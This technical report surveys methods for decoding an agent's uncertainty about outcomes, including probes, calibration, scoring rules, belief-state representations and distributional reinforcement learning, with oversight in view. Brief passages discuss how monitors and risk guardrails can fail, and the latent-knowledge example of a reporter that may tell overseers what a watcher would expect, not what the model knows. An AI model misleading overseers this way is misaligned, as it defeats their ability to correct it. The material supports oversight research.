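# Decoding an agent's uncertainty about the outcomes of its actions

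## Point predictions, outcome distributions and how to score them

A trained AI agent may choose actions using an internal estimate of what each one will lead to. Decoding the agent's uncertainty means recovering that estimate as a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, in which researchers train agents by reward, and on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Its methods for scoring probabilities come from weather forecasting.

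In reinforcement learning an agent deals with an environment in steps. At each step it receives the current state (or a partial view of it), takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward, along with a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. What the agent learns to maximise is usually the return, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the discounted sum of all rewards from time t onward:

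G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Bista's example is a drone that serves network users. Hovering over a crowd earns reward now, but if the battery is low, flying off to recharge may bring a larger return.

### Probes

In modern agents, the policy is usually a neural network. For each input, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from these activations while the network stays fixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes the simplest kind, a linear classifier fitted to predict a labelled property from the vector of activations x at one chosen layer. The classifier's score is w · x + b, so it depends only on how far x lies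 along the direction w.

Probes take little compute to run, because the network already computes the activations. Google DeepMind uses them in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes matched a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones.

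A probe's accuracy does not prove that the network represents the property, because the probe may rely on surface features of the input. The usual check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the input. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests and compared them with a classifier that used only the text. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. On a second set, the difference was as small as 0.03 for one of the models.

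### Reading a Sokoban agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to decode an agent's upcoming actions. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. A single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's design includes no explicit model of how the game works. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board.

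For every square, the researchers wanted to know from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The answer to each question is up, down, left, right or never. They could label a square only after the episode ended, so they ran the agent for 3,000 episodes and filled in the answers from what it did. Their smallest probe reads only the 32 activations at the square and computes a score for each answer, which takes 32 × 5 = 160 weights. On 1,000 further episodes, these probes did far better than similar probes that read the raw board. Probes that read the surrounding 3×3 patch, with 1,440 weights, did only a little better than the smallest ones, which suggests that the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

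Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent acts on the information the probes decode. A probe's weights for an answer form a vector, and adding that vector to the activations at a square should push the network towards that answer. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In the matching test with boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, have since worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Particular channels hold the future moves. Negative values at obstacles spread back along a blocked path and erase its last steps, which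 lets another path form.

This is about as good as decoding gets at present, and it yields a point prediction, with one answer per square and one plan for the board. The probes also compute a probability for each of the five answers, since Bush and colleagues fitted them by logistic regression. These probabilities reflect how cleanly 160 weights can separate the answers in the training episodes, not how uncertain the agent is. A poor probe could give uncertain probabilities although the agent's plan is firmly settled. Even accurate probabilities for single squares wouldn't determine a distribution over plans, because a square may have a probability of 50% when one of two equally likely routes crosses it or when a dozen less likely routes do.

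### What a single prediction hides

Suppose one action pays 45 for certain. Another pays 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.05, a bet that *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses to explain risk aversion. The average result of the bet is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so a prediction of the average is the same for both actions. A prediction of the most likely result is worse, because it is 100 for the bet and 45 for the safe action, which favours the bet.

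The remedy is to predict the whole outcome distribution. In Bista's invented figures for the drone, hovering brings returns between 8 and 12 over eight runs, with a mean of 10.0. Flying towards the priority users has a mean of 10.5, but one run in eight ends at −10. A standard agent that learns only average returns will fly, while one that ranks actions by their 10% quantile, the value below which a tenth of the results fall, will hover. Some agents learn a distribution over returns during training, and their predictions are the easiest to decode.

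A rare outcome may matter more to an overseer than all the others together. If an action is most likely harmless but has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, a correct report of the most likely outcome will omit the disaster. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 proposal for a non-agentic AI that would check other systems' actions, describes a subtler case, in which two explanations fit the available data equally well but only one implies that an action is harmful. Ordinary training can leave a network fully confident in either one. An overseer would rather have the average over both, which is a 50% chance of harm if one explanation makes harm certain and the other rules it out.

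*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a rule for blocking outputs on such numbers. A predictor estimates the probability p of a specified harm from a candidate action. The system withholds its output if the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), exceed the log-odds of harm from doing nothing by more than a set threshold. An action that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 5% increases the log-odds by about 1.65.

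How well a guardrail works when it blocks actions above a risk threshold depends on both the threshold and the accuracy of the risk estimates. In simulations for *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), one guardrail brought deaths close to zero when the threshold was low enough, but the death rate was high at a threshold of 0.1. The risks of allowed actions accumulate, so ten independent actions that each carry a 10% risk of death together carry a 65% chance of at least one death. Under some settings, a different guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true risk was 50%.

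These proposals train a separate predictor to supply the probabilities, whereas decoding looks for them inside the agent. Decoding is therefore a case of extracting a model's latent knowledge, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes as an open problem. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. Some plans produce a reassuring picture only because someone has tampered with the camera. The model needs that fact to predict the picture, but the picture doesn't show it. A reporter trained on cases that people can check might learn to translate the model's internal information, or it might learn to answer as a person watching the video would. The two can be indistinguishable on those training cases.

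### Chance and ignorance

An agent may assign an outcome a probability of 50% because of chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) or because of its own ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). More data or computation would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The toss of a fair coin is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. In Sokoban, every push has a fixed effect, so apart from any randomness in its own choices, an agent with even odds of solving a level is uncertain because it hasn't worked the level out. An overseer can have someone investigate when the uncertainty is epistemic, but only a different action helps when it is aleatoric.

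The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. *JUCAL* (2026), on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric. Nor does enough data always remove epistemic uncertainty, as the usual definition claims. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. A hidden fair coin fixes the outcome in situation B and has no influence in situation A, and all the training data come from A. No amount of further data from A reveals how the coin fell, while one observation in B reveals it completely. The uncertainty is clearly epistemic, but whether data can reduce it depends on where the data come from.

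### Calibration

Whatever its origin, a probability can prove right or wrong only over many cases. A forecaster is calibrated if events given 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. In symbols, with f(X) for the forecast in case X and Y = 1 if the event occurs:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s for every s

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of calibration to meteorology and reproduces a table of rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. A single dry day after an 80% forecast would not have shown whether such forecasts were too high. Grouping forecasts into bins like this is unavoidable when few of them share exactly the same value. Bins that are too wide hide real differences, and bins that are too narrow contain too few cases to give a reliable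 frequency.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, "calibration" has several meanings. Confidence calibration, the weakest, checks only the probability of the outcome the forecaster rates most likely. Classwise calibration checks the probabilities for each outcome separately, and multiclass calibration checks the entire set of probabilities at once. An overseer can't use confidence calibration to check whether disasters given a 5% probability happen 5% of the time, because another outcome is rated more likely.

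A risk threshold works as intended only if the risk scores are calibrated. If letting a disaster through is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless action, the policy with the least expected harm blocks every action with a risk above 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. Applying that threshold to an agent's scores requires that actions rated at 5% go wrong one time in twenty. However, an engineer can easily add calibration afterwards by using past scores and outcomes to fit a curve that turns overconfident scores into calibrated probabilities. A readout's good calibration may therefore come entirely from the fitted curve rather than from the agent.

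### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades each forecast directly against what happened, with no bins. Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both scores. With several outcomes, the log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no event this gives twice the figure above, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

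A rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Both of these are strictly proper. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only the first term depends on the forecast. It vanishes at p = q and nowhere else. Plain absolute error, |p − y|, fails the test. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which for any q above one half is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster who thinks rain 60% likely does best by announcing that it is certain.

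The Brier and log scores treat rare events differently. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 5% and a forecaster puts it at zero. The expected Brier score worsens only from 0.0475 to 0.05, a difference that noise could easily hide. The log score becomes infinite the first time the disaster happens. A good average Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is accurate about rare disasters, the outcomes an overseer cares about most.

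### A calibrated forecast that carries no information

Suppose an agent encounters two kinds of state equally often and succeeds 90% of the time in the first and 50% in the second, so its overall success rate is 70%. One forecaster always predicts a 0.7 chance of success. Another can tell the states apart and predicts 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, because whenever either forecaster gives a particular probability, the agent succeeds at that rate on average.

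The constant forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The other forecast scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 in the easier states and 0.25 in the harder ones, an average of 0.17. The table adds a third forecaster, who can also tell the states apart but always gives a probability 0.1 too low.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
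| Always 0.7 | Yes | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 or 0.5 | Yes | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 or 0.4 | No | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The miscalibrated forecaster beats the calibrated constant on every measure because a proper score has two parts. Calibration loss is the penalty for stating probabilities that differ from the observed frequencies, and refinement loss is the penalty for giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. This split is an old result for the Brier score, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives it for every proper scoring rule. The third forecaster's 0.18 consists of 0.01 for calibration and 0.17 for refinement, and reading 0.8 as 0.9 and 0.4 as 0.5 removes the 0.01. No such correction can improve the constant forecast, because it would only replace 0.7 with another single number.

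Silva Filho and colleagues describe a second split, which connects the scores to chance and ignorance. Of the constant forecaster's 0.21, 0.04 comes from not knowing which kind of state the agent is in. The remaining 0.17 is irreducible for anyone who knows only the kind of state. This limit is also why even the ideal forecaster's AUROC is only 0.74. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for the ideal forecaster and the one who is always 0.1 too low.

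A forecast can therefore be calibrated without containing any information about the case at hand. Suppose an overseer halts the agent whenever the predicted chance of failure exceeds 40%. The constant forecast always predicts 30%, so the overseer never halts the agent, even in the half of all states where its actual chance of failure is 50%.

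## Choosing what to decode, and whether training gives the agent reason to hold it

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, so anyone who wants to decode an agent's uncertainty must first choose which distribution to decode. The Tiger problem, a classic game that Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, is enough to distinguish four candidates. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other earns 10. The agent can also give up one point to listen for a clue about where the tiger is. Suppose clues are correct 80% of the time, and an agent has listened once, heard the tiger on the left, and is about to open the right-hand door.

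Outcome frequencies describe how often each result follows an action. Over many games that begin like this one, the right-hand door hides the treasure 80% of the time. The belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the environment, given everything the agent has observed. The correct belief here puts the tiger on the left with probability 80%, but an agent that has learned to trust its hearing too much might assign 95%. The agent's output distribution gives the probability that its network selects each action, say 99% for the right-hand door. The agent's expectation is the distribution over consequences that it bases its choice on, in this case a 95% chance of treasure. Under that expectation, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points on average, but the true average is −12. An overseer who could compare the expectation with the outcome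 frequencies would see the mistake before the agent opens the door.

| Distribution | In the example | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome frequencies | Treasure, 80% | Repeated rollouts, or one recorded outcome from each of many situations |
| Belief state | Tiger on the left, 80% if correct, 95% for this agent | For the correct belief, Bayes' rule or the true hidden states; for the agent's own, none |
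| Output distribution | Open the right-hand door, 99% | The network's output probabilities, or repeated sampling |
| Agent's expectation | Treasure, 95% | None |

The output distribution is the easiest to obtain, but it is also the easiest to misread, because an agent's confidence in its action can differ from its confidence in the outcome. The agent in the example is nearly certain of its action but should be quite unsure of the result. Another agent might give each of two routes a 50% probability because both lead safely to the goal and it has no preference between them.

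A saved game includes the tiger's position, so every rollout that restarts from it and opens the right-hand door ends the same way, and the measured frequency of treasure is either 0% or 100%. To recover the 80%, an engineer has to resample the tiger's position before each rollout, with probabilities that fit what the agent has heard. Without a simulator, the engineer observes only one outcome per situation and so needs many situations.

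An engineer who knows the rules of the environment can compute the correct belief state by Bayes' rule. Alternatively, a probe can learn from the tiger's true position. Under the log score, it does best by outputting how often the tiger is on the left among all cases with the same activations. Both methods give the correct belief, which may differ from the agent's own. If the agent's activations encode 95% whenever the truth is 80%, a probe trained on true positions will learn to output 80%, which hides the agent's overconfidence.

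Nobody can record what an agent expected, so there are no labels for its expectation. If training has shaped one of the agent's outputs into a forecast, researchers can read the expectation from that output. Otherwise, they can train a probe on real outcomes and test separately whether the agent's choices depend on what the probe decodes. Both approaches work only if the agent holds a distribution over outcomes, and whether it does depends on its training.

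### Why an agent trained on average return would track beliefs

An agent trained only to collect reward has no instruction to represent probabilities. They become useful when it can't see the full state. Let h be the history, meaning all observations and actions so far, and let b(s) = P(s | h) be the belief state. Let Q(h, a) be the highest average return the agent can obtain after taking action a with history h. A standard result is that, for some function V of beliefs and actions,

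Q(h, a) = V(b, a) for every h and a

The best action values depend on the history only through the belief. To see why, note that b determines the average reward of each action and the probability of each next observation. It also determines the next belief b′, because after action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here T is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and O is the probability of observing o in s′. The same reasoning applies to b′ and every later belief, so if two histories lead to the same belief, any given plan has the same average return after either one.

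In the Tiger problem, a second clue pointing left raises the probability from 80% to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%, while a second clue pointing right instead returns it to 50%. The sequences (left, left, right) and (right, left, left) both end at 80%, so the agent can forget the order of the clues without losing information about where the tiger is.

The belief is sufficient for choosing well, but an agent may not need all of it. Suppose one situation leads to a certain reward of 5 and another to 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent has no decisions left to make in either. Training on average return pushes the network's estimate towards 5 in both cases, although the variance is 0 in the first and 25 in the second. The network may therefore give both situations the same activations without performing worse, in which case no probe on those activations can distinguish them. A chess network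 with a single value output may lose the probability of a draw in the same way. The network has to represent the situations differently only if a later decision depends on the difference.

Changing the training objective can remove this indifference. *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, a 2022 paper on agents that learn across many tasks, notes that ideal agents of this kind respond only to the average return, and it changes their training to make them sensitive to risk. Sometimes ordinary reward is enough, as in a task with fatal hazards from *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026). The mean and covariance of the belief do not reveal which configuration is safe, so an agent can succeed only by keeping finer detail about the belief's shape.

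### Measuring beliefs in recurrent Q-networks

The sufficiency argument gives a reason to expect networks to track beliefs, but training might still fail to produce them. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) looked for beliefs in recurrent networks. A recurrent network's memory is a vector of activations that it updates with each new action and observation. They trained five types of network to estimate Q(h, a), four times each, without including beliefs in the training data.

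One of their environments, the T-Maze, is a corridor that ends in a junction. At the start, the agent sees whether the treasure is up or down at the far end, and it must remember this for the 50 or 100 steps it takes to get there. The agent receives a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and -0.1 for bumping into a wall. In a stochastic version, the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3 at each step. It then can't be sure how far it has come, because the squares between the start and the junction look alike. In the other environment, Mountain Hike, the agent walks towards a summit with slightly random steps and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. A harder variant also hides which way the agent is facing.

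Lambrechts and colleagues computed the correct belief in the maze by Bayes' rule. On the mountain, where positions are continuous, they used a particle filter. This method represents the belief by a cloud of sampled states, moves each one according to the dynamics, and weights it by how well it explains the new observation. They then estimated the mutual information between the network's memory m and the belief b:

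I(m; b) = E[log₂ (p(m, b) / (p(m) p(b)))]

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are unrelated. The estimate came from another neural network and is a lower bound on the true value.

Both the mutual information and the agents' return rose during training. The table gives their correlation over all five types of network.

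| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, length 50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Some correlation would arise because return and information about the belief both grow with training. But in the 50-step maze, the types of network with higher returns at a given stage of training also had more information about the belief, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return. The best had about 6.5 bits, close to the upper limit of log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits set by the maze's 102 non-terminal states.

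However, that near-perfect score is little evidence about uncertainty, because the agent in the ordinary T-Maze can always work out exactly where it is. The correct belief therefore puts probability 1 on a single state, and a network can match it by remembering the sign and counting its steps. The stochastic maze and the mountain are better tests because their correct beliefs are spread over several states. In the stochastic maze, the best policies had at least 4.5 bits.

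The researchers also added one or four extra variables that drifted at random and did not affect reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the agent's information about the relevant part of the belief generally rose and its information about the irrelevant part fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. One type of network showed neither trend in the maze, and it also performed badly.

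These opposite trends are the strongest evidence in the study. The belief is a function of the history, so a network that merely stored every observation would also have all the information about the belief, but it would not lose information about the irrelevant variables. The same finding should concern an overseer, because the agent's activations may lose information about a hazard that never affected its reward.

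### Training on prediction

In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks without reward, on data from an agent that moved at random. The networks learned either to predict the next image or to distinguish real future observations from random ones. A separate classifier then estimated the agent's position from the activations. In a simple grid world where the agent sees only the 5×5 square around it, the decoded position was widely spread at first and narrowed as the agent's moves ruled places out. It shrank to three neighbouring possibilities when the agent saw a wall at step 32, and became certain roughly 20 steps later.

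The information these networks retained depended on what they had to predict. In a 3D room with two objects that the agent could see but not interact with, the objects' positions could no longer be decoded once the agent turned away. In a second room, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, which changed everything it saw next. The classifier's loss on object positions fell from 0.164 to 0.086 for the best method, and the activations retained the positions after the objects left view. When the agent had seen only one object, the classifier spread its prediction for the other over the places where it could still be.

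### Telling a belief from a stored history

Recurrent meta-learning agents offer a stricter test. Researchers train such an agent on many related tasks, so it has to find out which task it is facing each time. With two slot machines of unknown payout rates, for example, the correct belief depends only on the number of wins and losses on each machine. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found that trained networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents on 14 small tasks (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020).

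To compare the network's internal workings with the ideal agent's, the researchers fitted a mapping from the network's states to the ideal agent's and another in the opposite direction. They checked whether the mapped states matched the other system's actual states and led to the same outputs. The mapping from network to ideal agent worked well. The reverse mapping was less accurate, probably because the network's memory distinguished histories that the ideal agent treats as the same, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

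On the slot-machine tasks, the states of untrained networks also mapped well onto the correct beliefs. A large recurrent network with random weights is likely to map each history to a different state, and a flexible enough probe can then compute the belief itself from the stored history. A probe's success on a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to represent the belief, unless the same probe fails on an untrained network.

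Kuo and colleagues applied the two-way test to a wider range of tasks, including the Tiger problem. They compared agents trained on reward alone with agents whose memory was trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards. Both came close to the best possible return on most tasks, but the states of the predictive agents matched the correct beliefs more closely. An agent can therefore earn a near-optimal return without holding its belief in a compact form that is easy to read. On the hardest version of the Tiger problem, and on a task where the agent must give up some reward for a clue and then use it, only the predictive agents reached the best return. They also adapted better when clues became more reliable than in training, with an average return of −15.9, compared with −25.6 for the agents trained on reward alone.

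Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, reached a more favourable conclusion without probes. They compared an ordinary recurrent agent with a second agent, whose memory they erased after each episode but which they told the current task. The two behaved alike, which suggests that the ordinary agent's memory had carried the identity of the task. But each environment had only two tasks, and in the slot-machine environment a single pull revealed the task, so the experiment could hardly show whether the agent's memory holds intermediate probabilities.

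### Belief-state geometry in transformers

Language models train on a different objective, the log score of their prediction for the next token (a word or piece of a word). This objective penalises confusing a certain 5 with an even gamble on 0 or 10. Suppose the two situations are equally common and the model has to predict the payoff as a token. A model that distinguishes them averages a log score of ½ × 0 + ½ × ln 2 = 0.35. A model that merges them does best by assigning 50% to 5 and 25% each to 0 and 10, which gives a worse average of 1.04.

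In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. With three hidden states, every belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one process, the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers used 20% of the data to fit a linear map from the transformer's 64 final-layer activations to the correct belief, and the map's output showed the fractal on the remaining 80%. The fractal emerged gradually as the transformer trained. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

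Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). In this case they had to combine the activations of all layers, because no single layer contained the whole belief.

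They used processes with only three to five hidden states and did not test how the network updates its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the text, alters the ideal update.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved from toy networks to six open language models. Each model read 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov process without any explanation. Linear probes recovered beliefs about the hidden state with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99 across 40 processes, while shuffled beliefs gave very low values. A harder control used sequences without the long-range structure. For most types of process, beliefs computed from the last few letters were still surprisingly easy to decode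 when the model had read these sequences, so a high R² alone can mislead. The extra accuracy on the real sequences is more meaningful, and it varied between processes roughly as theory predicts.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implies, while a random belief had no such effect. The predictions follow directly from the belief, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the rest of the belief for anything beyond the next token. For most combinations of model and process, a readout from an intermediate layer predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did. Activations can therefore contain a more accurate distribution than the one a model outputs.

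In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on synthetic records of agents that respond to each other. The transformers represented a separate belief about each agent, which linear probes recovered with R² of at least 0.992 in the main experiment. Inserting a different belief about one agent moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the intended ones, although this did not work for every process. Keeping the beliefs separate reduces the dimensions needed for N agents of the kind tested from 9^N − 1 to 8N, or from 728 to 24 for three agents. When the researchers hid one agent's actions from the record, the beliefs became entangled and the transformer needed more dimensions.

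All these transformers predict sequences and take no actions of their own. The report later covers work on decoding beliefs from language-model agents and on testing whether the agents use those beliefs.

### From a belief to a distribution over consequences

A belief concerns the present, whereas an overseer wants to know what will follow. For a given action a and policy π, the two are related by

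P(outcome | h, a) = Σ_s b(s) P(outcome | s, a, π)

The second factor depends on the environment's dynamics and on what the agent will do later. If the agent in the Tiger problem opens the right-hand door immediately, its policy no longer matters, and an 80% belief that the tiger is on the left means an 80% chance of treasure.

Now suppose the tiger can move. In one version that Kuo and colleagues used, it changes doors with probability 0.9 at each step. If one step passes before the door opens, the probability that the tiger is on the left falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. The same belief and the same action now lead to the tiger 74% of the time. Someone who used a probe to read the belief perfectly, but assumed the tiger stays still, would still forecast the outcome badly.

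The agent's chance of meeting the tiger depends on its policy as soon as it has another decision to make. Suppose the tiger stays where it is and the agent, still 80% sure of its location, listens again. One policy is to open a door after this second clue, choosing at random if the two clues disagree. The clues agree with probability 0.68, and the agent then finds the treasure 94% of the time. They disagree with probability 0.32, and it then finds the treasure half the time. Its overall chance of meeting the tiger is still 20%. A more patient policy is to keep listening until one side is two clues ahead, which cuts that chance to 6% but requires more listening. The agent has the same belief and takes the same next action under both policies, but its risk is more than three times as high under the first.

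To reconstruct what the agent expects, a decoder would need the agent's own version of the dynamics and of its future behaviour. If the decoder uses the true dynamics and behaviour instead, its forecast may be better than the agent's, but it does not represent what the agent expects. Alver and Precup point out that accurate belief updates require a model of the dynamics, so an agent with accurate beliefs must encode one somewhere in its weights. This does not mean that a forecast from that model is available when the agent chooses an action. A network that learns a whole return distribution combines the belief, the dynamics and the policy during training, and its output can be read directly.

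## Reading the return distribution of a reinforcement-learning agent

An agent that outputs a return distribution needs no probe, because its training objective defines what each output number stands for. The difficulty lies in training it, since nobody can supply the true distribution for every state. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent with an equation that links the distribution in one state to the distributions in the states that follow:

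Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′)

This is the distributional Bellman equation. Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, R is the next reward, S′ is the next state and A′ is the action the policy takes there. The sign =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation, which standard agents use to learn average returns.

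Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and then leads to one of two states with equal probability. The return from the first state is always 0, and the return from the second is equally likely to be 0 or 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the action's return is 1 with probability 75% and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 with probability 25%. The ordinary Bellman equation gives only the average, 3.25, which is not one of the possible returns.

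If the policy stays fixed, applying the equation repeatedly leads to the true return distribution from any starting guess. Bellemare and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when the agent also improves its policy. In their example, the agent must choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. If ε is 0.01, the gamble is only 0.01 better on average. Underestimating its mean by slightly more than that makes the agent switch to the certain 0, and the predicted variance for the preceding state drops from 1 to 0 while the predicted mean hardly changes. The agent's predicted spread can therefore be unstable wherever two actions have nearly the same average return.

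### C51: fixed values, learned probabilities

A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so each design restricts the form. Bellemare and colleagues fixed 51 possible returns, called atoms, at intervals of 0.4 from −10 to 10. For each action, their agent, C51, outputs a probability for every atom. It learns from recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′:

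1. A slowly updated copy of the network predicts a distribution for every action in s′, and the algorithm selects the action with the highest mean.
2. The algorithm moves each atom z of that distribution to r + γz, along with its probability.
3. The moved values usually fall between atoms, so the algorithm splits the probability of each one between its two neighbours, with more going to the nearer. Values outside the range go to the atom at that end.
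4. The network adjusts its own probabilities for a in s to improve their average log score under this target distribution.

The splitting in step 3 is known as the projection, and it can create uncertainty that doesn't exist. Take a smaller agent with atoms at 0, 1 and 2, a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, and let the next state have a certain return of 1. The correct return is 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Since there is no atom at 1.2, the projection puts 80% of the probability at 1 and 20% at 2. The mean is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, but the variance is now

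0.8 × (1 − 1.2)² + 0.2 × (2 − 1.2)² = 0.16

although the return is certain. An overseer who asked for the chance of a return below 1.1 would get 80%, when the true chance is zero.

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) prove in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the projection preserves the mean as long as every value lies within the range of the atoms. However, the variance it adds builds up as each state learns from the next. With C51's spacing of 0.4, one projection adds at most 0.4²/4 = 0.04, and each further step back multiplies the variance already present by γ². With γ = 0.99, the total can approach 0.04/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 2, a standard deviation of about 1.4. Bellemare and colleagues observed broad, bell-shaped predictions in Atari video games, which are almost entirely deterministic, and suspected that the fixed atoms were responsible.

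The predictions can still be informative. At one point in the game Space Invaders, three of the agent's actions would fire its laser too early and eventually lose the game. C51 assigned a substantial probability to a return of 0 for those three actions, while it predicted distributions for the safe actions that were similar to one another.

### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, learned values

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed C51's design. Their agent, QR-DQN, outputs N return values for each action, each with a fixed probability of 1/N. With the 200 values they used on Atari, the network estimates the quantiles at 0.25%, 0.75%, 1.25% and so on to 99.75%. The network can output any values, so the designer doesn't have to guess the range of returns.

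To make an output settle at a particular quantile, training uses the pinball loss. If u is the observed return minus the prediction, the loss for the quantile at level τ is

ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

For the 10% quantile, the loss is 0.1 when a prediction is 1 too low and 0.9 when it is 1 too high. Raising the prediction slightly increases the loss by 0.9 times the change for each return below it and reduces the loss by 0.1 times the change for each return above it. These effects cancel when a tenth of the returns lie below the prediction. Dabney and colleagues print the right formula but swap the two weights in the sentence before it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) explains the weights correctly.

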